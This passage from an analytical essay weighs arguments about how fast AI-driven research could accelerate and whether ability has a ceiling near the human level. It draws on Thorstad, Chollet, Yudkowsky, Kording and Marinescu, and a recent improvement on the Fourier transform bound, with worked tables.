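Such limits are hard to enforce, since a company that keeps to them may fall behind one that doesn't. Dean and Larsen think companies could evade a simple audit of their compute, but they also think stricter measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic has begun to publish some of the relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

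### Thorstad's combined case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) combines several of these limits into one argument against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and hardware eventually runs into limits on energy, money and the size of atoms. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance.

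Fast growth has also misled forecasters before. In 1960, a famous model of world population implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

The argument is strong against an explosion that continues through many rounds of improvement, because anyone who predicts one has to show that none of these limits will stop it, and evidence from a few years of rapid progress can't show that. But a much smaller acceleration would still matter. In Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck, nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest does not, yet the whole process can still become up to ten times as fast. At the maximum speed, two years would bring twenty years of progress.

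The point about linear improvements is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. If a chess program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. METR published one the following year, the time horizon, though it measures the length of tasks and not intelligence itself.

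### Will organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much more of the case for rapid progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's ability. Narayanan and Kapoor laid the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

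This is mainly a claim about AI's effects, and it could be true even if AI ability grew explosively inside a single company. An AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Slow adoption would still leave the company less revenue to spend on chips, so it could eventually slow research too.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This bears more directly on the capability curve, because research involves both. The gap can grow even while AI improves at both kinds of task, if it improves faster at the checkable ones. Suppose researchers now spend half their time on each, and AI doubles the speed of checkable work every three months but doubles the speed of open-ended work only once a year. Research as a whole would be 3.6 times as fast after one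 year and 7.9 times as fast after two. From then on, its speed would roughly double each year, with almost all of the gain coming from faster open-ended work.

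## Is there a ceiling on ability, and is it near the human level?

AI ability almost certainly has a ceiling, but there is little reason to expect it near the human level. Research taste may have less room to grow than intelligence in general, because even perfect judgement can't predict chance events, and the most it can save is the experiments that laboratories now waste. No amount of chips, money or other resources would remove a limit of this kind.

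### Three kinds of ceiling

Progress could level off because of a limit on intelligence itself, on what extra intelligence can accomplish, or on how efficient AI software can become.

Intelligence would reach its limit in a reasoner that drew the best possible conclusions from its evidence. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of this kind. It considers every computer program that could have produced the evidence and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer can run it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even a reasoner this good would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that began with the odds against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

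Extra intelligence can stop being useful long before that. A genius who plays noughts and crosses against a careful child can only draw, because the child can always prevent a win.

The limit on software efficiency is the least computation that could produce a given ability. A software intelligence explosion adds no chips, so it has to end when the software reaches this limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. In most runs of Kwa's model, published by METR, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, which is possible only if software has that much room to improve. Ord notes that the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best possible program on the same chips. Progress could therefore flatten and then resume if someone found a different kind of algorithm.

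An explosion might also stall below all of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at very different levels of ability.

### How much can perfect judgement save?

Suppose a laboratory has a long list of proposed experiments, and one in 20 would produce a useful result. A researcher who chose at random would run 20 experiments, on average, for each useful result. A researcher who chose perfectly would run only one, and so would be 20 times as productive. Nobody could improve on that without adding better ideas to the list.

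Real researchers choose better than chance, so they have less to gain.

| Share of chosen experiments that are useful | Largest possible gain from choosing better |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 100% | none |

The AI Futures Model extrapolates to a superintelligent researcher whose experiments are worth about 50 times as much as the median researcher's. If one in 20 of the median researcher's experiments is useful, choosing better among them can make the average experiment at most 20 times as valuable. The remaining factor of 2.5 has to come from better ideas or from learning more from each result.

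The limit is higher if some useful experiments are much more valuable than others. Suppose one experiment in 20 is useful, and one useful experiment in ten is worth 100 units while the other useful ones are worth 1 unit each. The average experiment is then worth about 0.55 units, so a researcher who ran only the most valuable ones would do about 180 times better. But only one proposal in 200 is that good, so the laboratory would need about 200 proposals for every experiment it ran. AI could probably write that many easily, though many might repeat the same few ideas.

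Even a researcher who chooses experiments perfectly has to run some. An experiment with two possible outcomes can be relied on to rule out only half of a set of equally likely explanations, so narrowing 1,000 explanations down to one takes about ten such experiments, however intelligent the researcher. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average, so good design can make the search at most about 50 times as fast. Speeding it up further would require experiments with more possible outcomes, such as ones that measure several things at once.

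Chance lowers the limit further. Even a perfect forecaster would mispredict some TasteVal scores, so no researcher can reliably pick every experiment that will succeed.

These limits apply to choosing experiments, which is only one source of progress. *You can't skip exploration* also lists doing more experiments and drawing more general lessons from each one. One researcher may conclude from a failed training run only that a setting was wrong, while another sees from the same run why a whole family of methods will fail. Research taste includes this kind of interpretation, so it could keep improving even after the choice of experiments is nearly perfect.

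### When does more intelligence stop helping?

Better judgement may also bring smaller and smaller benefits because it has to act through physical things. Kording and Marinescu (2025) call this intelligence saturation in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. A smarter control system helps a factory waste less material and run faster, but the machines still have a top speed, and making the system more intelligent stops helping once it gets everything it can out of them.

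Their model divides the economy into a physical sector, with output P, and an intelligence sector, with output I. Total output is

Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ sets the importance of the physical sector, and ρ determines how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs. A negative ρ puts a ceiling on output when one input (here P) is fixed, as in the AI Futures Model's formula for experiment throughput.

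The table uses Kording and Marinescu's main value of τ (0.2) and their range for ρ. Both sectors start at 1, and only intelligence grows.

| ρ | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| −0.67 (their main assumption) | 4.4 | 8.7 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 6.0 | 33 | about 10 million |
| 0.25 | 6.9 | 56 | no limit |

Under the main assumption, unlimited intelligence makes the economy only 11 times as productive. With ρ at −0.1, the ceiling is so high that something else would probably stop growth first. The value of ρ therefore matters much more than whether a ceiling exists, and nobody has measured it directly. Kording and Marinescu took their value from studies of how easily American manufacturers can substitute machines for workers.

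They also cite evidence that intelligence brings diminishing returns among people. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Two future Nobel prize winners scored too low on IQ tests to join a famous study of gifted children. But their rejection suggests that IQ tests miss something important to research, not that being better at research would have helped them little.

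Computers are a better test, since they became enormously cheaper but added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth in the 1990s and 2000s. This could reflect either saturation or slow adoption.

The paper is mainly about wages and output, so it does not imply that AI itself will stop improving. AI could become far more intelligent with little effect on the economy. Kording and Marinescu note that patents in computing have become more innovative since the 1980s, unlike research in many other fields, and suggest that intelligence may bring better returns when people use it to improve intelligence. AI research does need one physical input, chips for experiments, but, as Davidson argued, factories may be a poor guide to how far thinking can replace chips.

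### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an education, tools and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. As evidence, he said that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have equally exceptional power over the world. He added that science had advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though civilisation had been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years.

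In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs a lot. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, but AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all of it after playing against itself for three days.

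Yudkowsky also accepted that external limits can slow progress. He roughly guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers did not improve, progress might speed up only 50-fold, still enough to do in one year what now takes 50.

Chollet argued in 2017 that all intelligence is specialised, citing as evidence that each AI system of the time did one narrow job, such as playing Go or labelling pictures. This argument is weaker now that a single language model can write software, prove theorems and design experiments. Chollet also claimed that an AI could no more build something greater than itself than a single person could. Nobody has yet tested that claim, because people still direct the work when AI systems help to build their successors.

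The argument that ability depends on surroundings has held up better, since AI has improved fastest where companies can build practice tasks with answers a computer can check. If this continues, AI research taste may improve only as fast as companies can create situations for practising it.

### Why would the ceiling be near the human level?

Training AI on experts' ratings could hold it near their level, but companies can also train it on the results of real projects. Chollet has since offered a more general reason to expect a ceiling near the human level, which Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge that applies to new situations, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work barely changes it. Chollet thinks people are already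 close to that point, and that they can get most of machines' advantages in speed and memory by using computers and notebooks.

If this is right, it matters a great deal for research taste, which is largely the ability to learn a lot from few experiments. TasteVal is some evidence against it, because Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results with less than half the computing time. But a model that has read the whole literature might need fewer experiments because it knows more, without learning more efficiently.

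Towell accepts that people learn efficiently but denies that they are close to the best possible at every kind of problem. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and writing down 500 facts doesn't let anyone consider them all together. A protein's shape depends on interactions among many parts, and scientists with powerful computers struggled for decades to predict it before DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded. AI research may contain similar problems, since the best training recipe depends on many choices that affect one another.

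Towell also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats every other across all possible problems. Chollet used the same theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. The theorem is weak support for either position because it averages over every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern, while real problems have patterns that a better learner can find.

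The lack of any person far more capable than Einstein is also poor evidence of a ceiling. As MIRI argues, all human brains have nearly the same design, and nobody has one that is 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster. Comparing people therefore reveals little about what a different design could do. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzee is not much smarter than other chimpanzees, yet humans are smarter than all of them.

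These arguments remove the reasons for placing the ceiling at the human level, but they don't show how far above it the ceiling is. The best game-playing programs are far better than the best people, but games have fixed rules and a program can play millions of practice rounds, so that large gap may not carry over to research.

### A limit that turned out to be wrong

Experts can also be wrong about where a limit lies. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n steps for a signal with n measurements. For decades nobody found a method whose step count grew more slowly, and researchers commonly assumed that none existed.

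On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). OpenAI also beat n log n for multiplying whole numbers. Mathematicians had widely believed that n log n was the best possible, according to an October 2026 note by David Harvey. On 24 November OpenAI settled how many steps the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model, which allows only adding numbers and multiplying them by constants. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that the answer is about n times the square root of log n, and that a computer has checked the proof.

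| Measurements | log n | Square root of log n | Largest saving, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousand | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2-fold |
| About a million | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5-fold |
| About a billion | 30 | 5.5 | 5.5-fold |

The old limit was wrong, but the true one is not far beyond it. Even for a billion measurements, the improvement is only about fivefold, and constant factors that the formula leaves out could cancel it in practice. So a long record of failed attempts can mislead people about exactly where a limit is but still show roughly how much room for improvement remains.

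No comparable proof sets a limit on the efficiency of AI software. Mathematicians would struggle even to state the least computation that good research requires, because "be good at research" is not an exact task like "transform these numbers". AI software is also much younger than the fast Fourier transform, and its efficiency is still improving severalfold each year, so there is little sign yet of a nearby limit.

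### How much does the limit matter in the AI Futures Model?

The AI Futures Model sets an upper limit on research taste, but the limit is so far above the human range that it makes little difference within that range. The forecasters found that limits on intelligence slow the simulated takeoffs somewhat but usually don't greatly affect the time to superintelligence. This result depends on the limit being high, which nobody can yet check.

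A simplified version of the model shows the effect of a lower ceiling on taste. In this version, taste at first doubles 0.4 times for each doubling of software efficiency, and this rate falls linearly to zero as taste approaches its ceiling. Ideas become harder to find at the rate Lifland estimated (β = 0.3), and chips and coding ability stay fixed.

| AI taste, as a share of its ceiling | Time for each doubling of software efficiency, relative to the last |
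|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.96 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.07 |
| 100% | 1.23 |

Software progress stops accelerating when taste is only a quarter of the way to its ceiling. Progress continues even at the ceiling, because an AI with the best possible taste can still make discoveries, but each doubling then takes about 23 percent longer than the last.

With these numbers, progress would still be accelerating when AI matched the best human only if the ceiling were more than four times the best human's taste. Choosing experiments better could allow that much improvement on its own only if fewer than a quarter of the best researchers' experiments were useful, assuming all useful experiments are equally valuable. Otherwise, AI would also need to have better ideas or learn more from each result.
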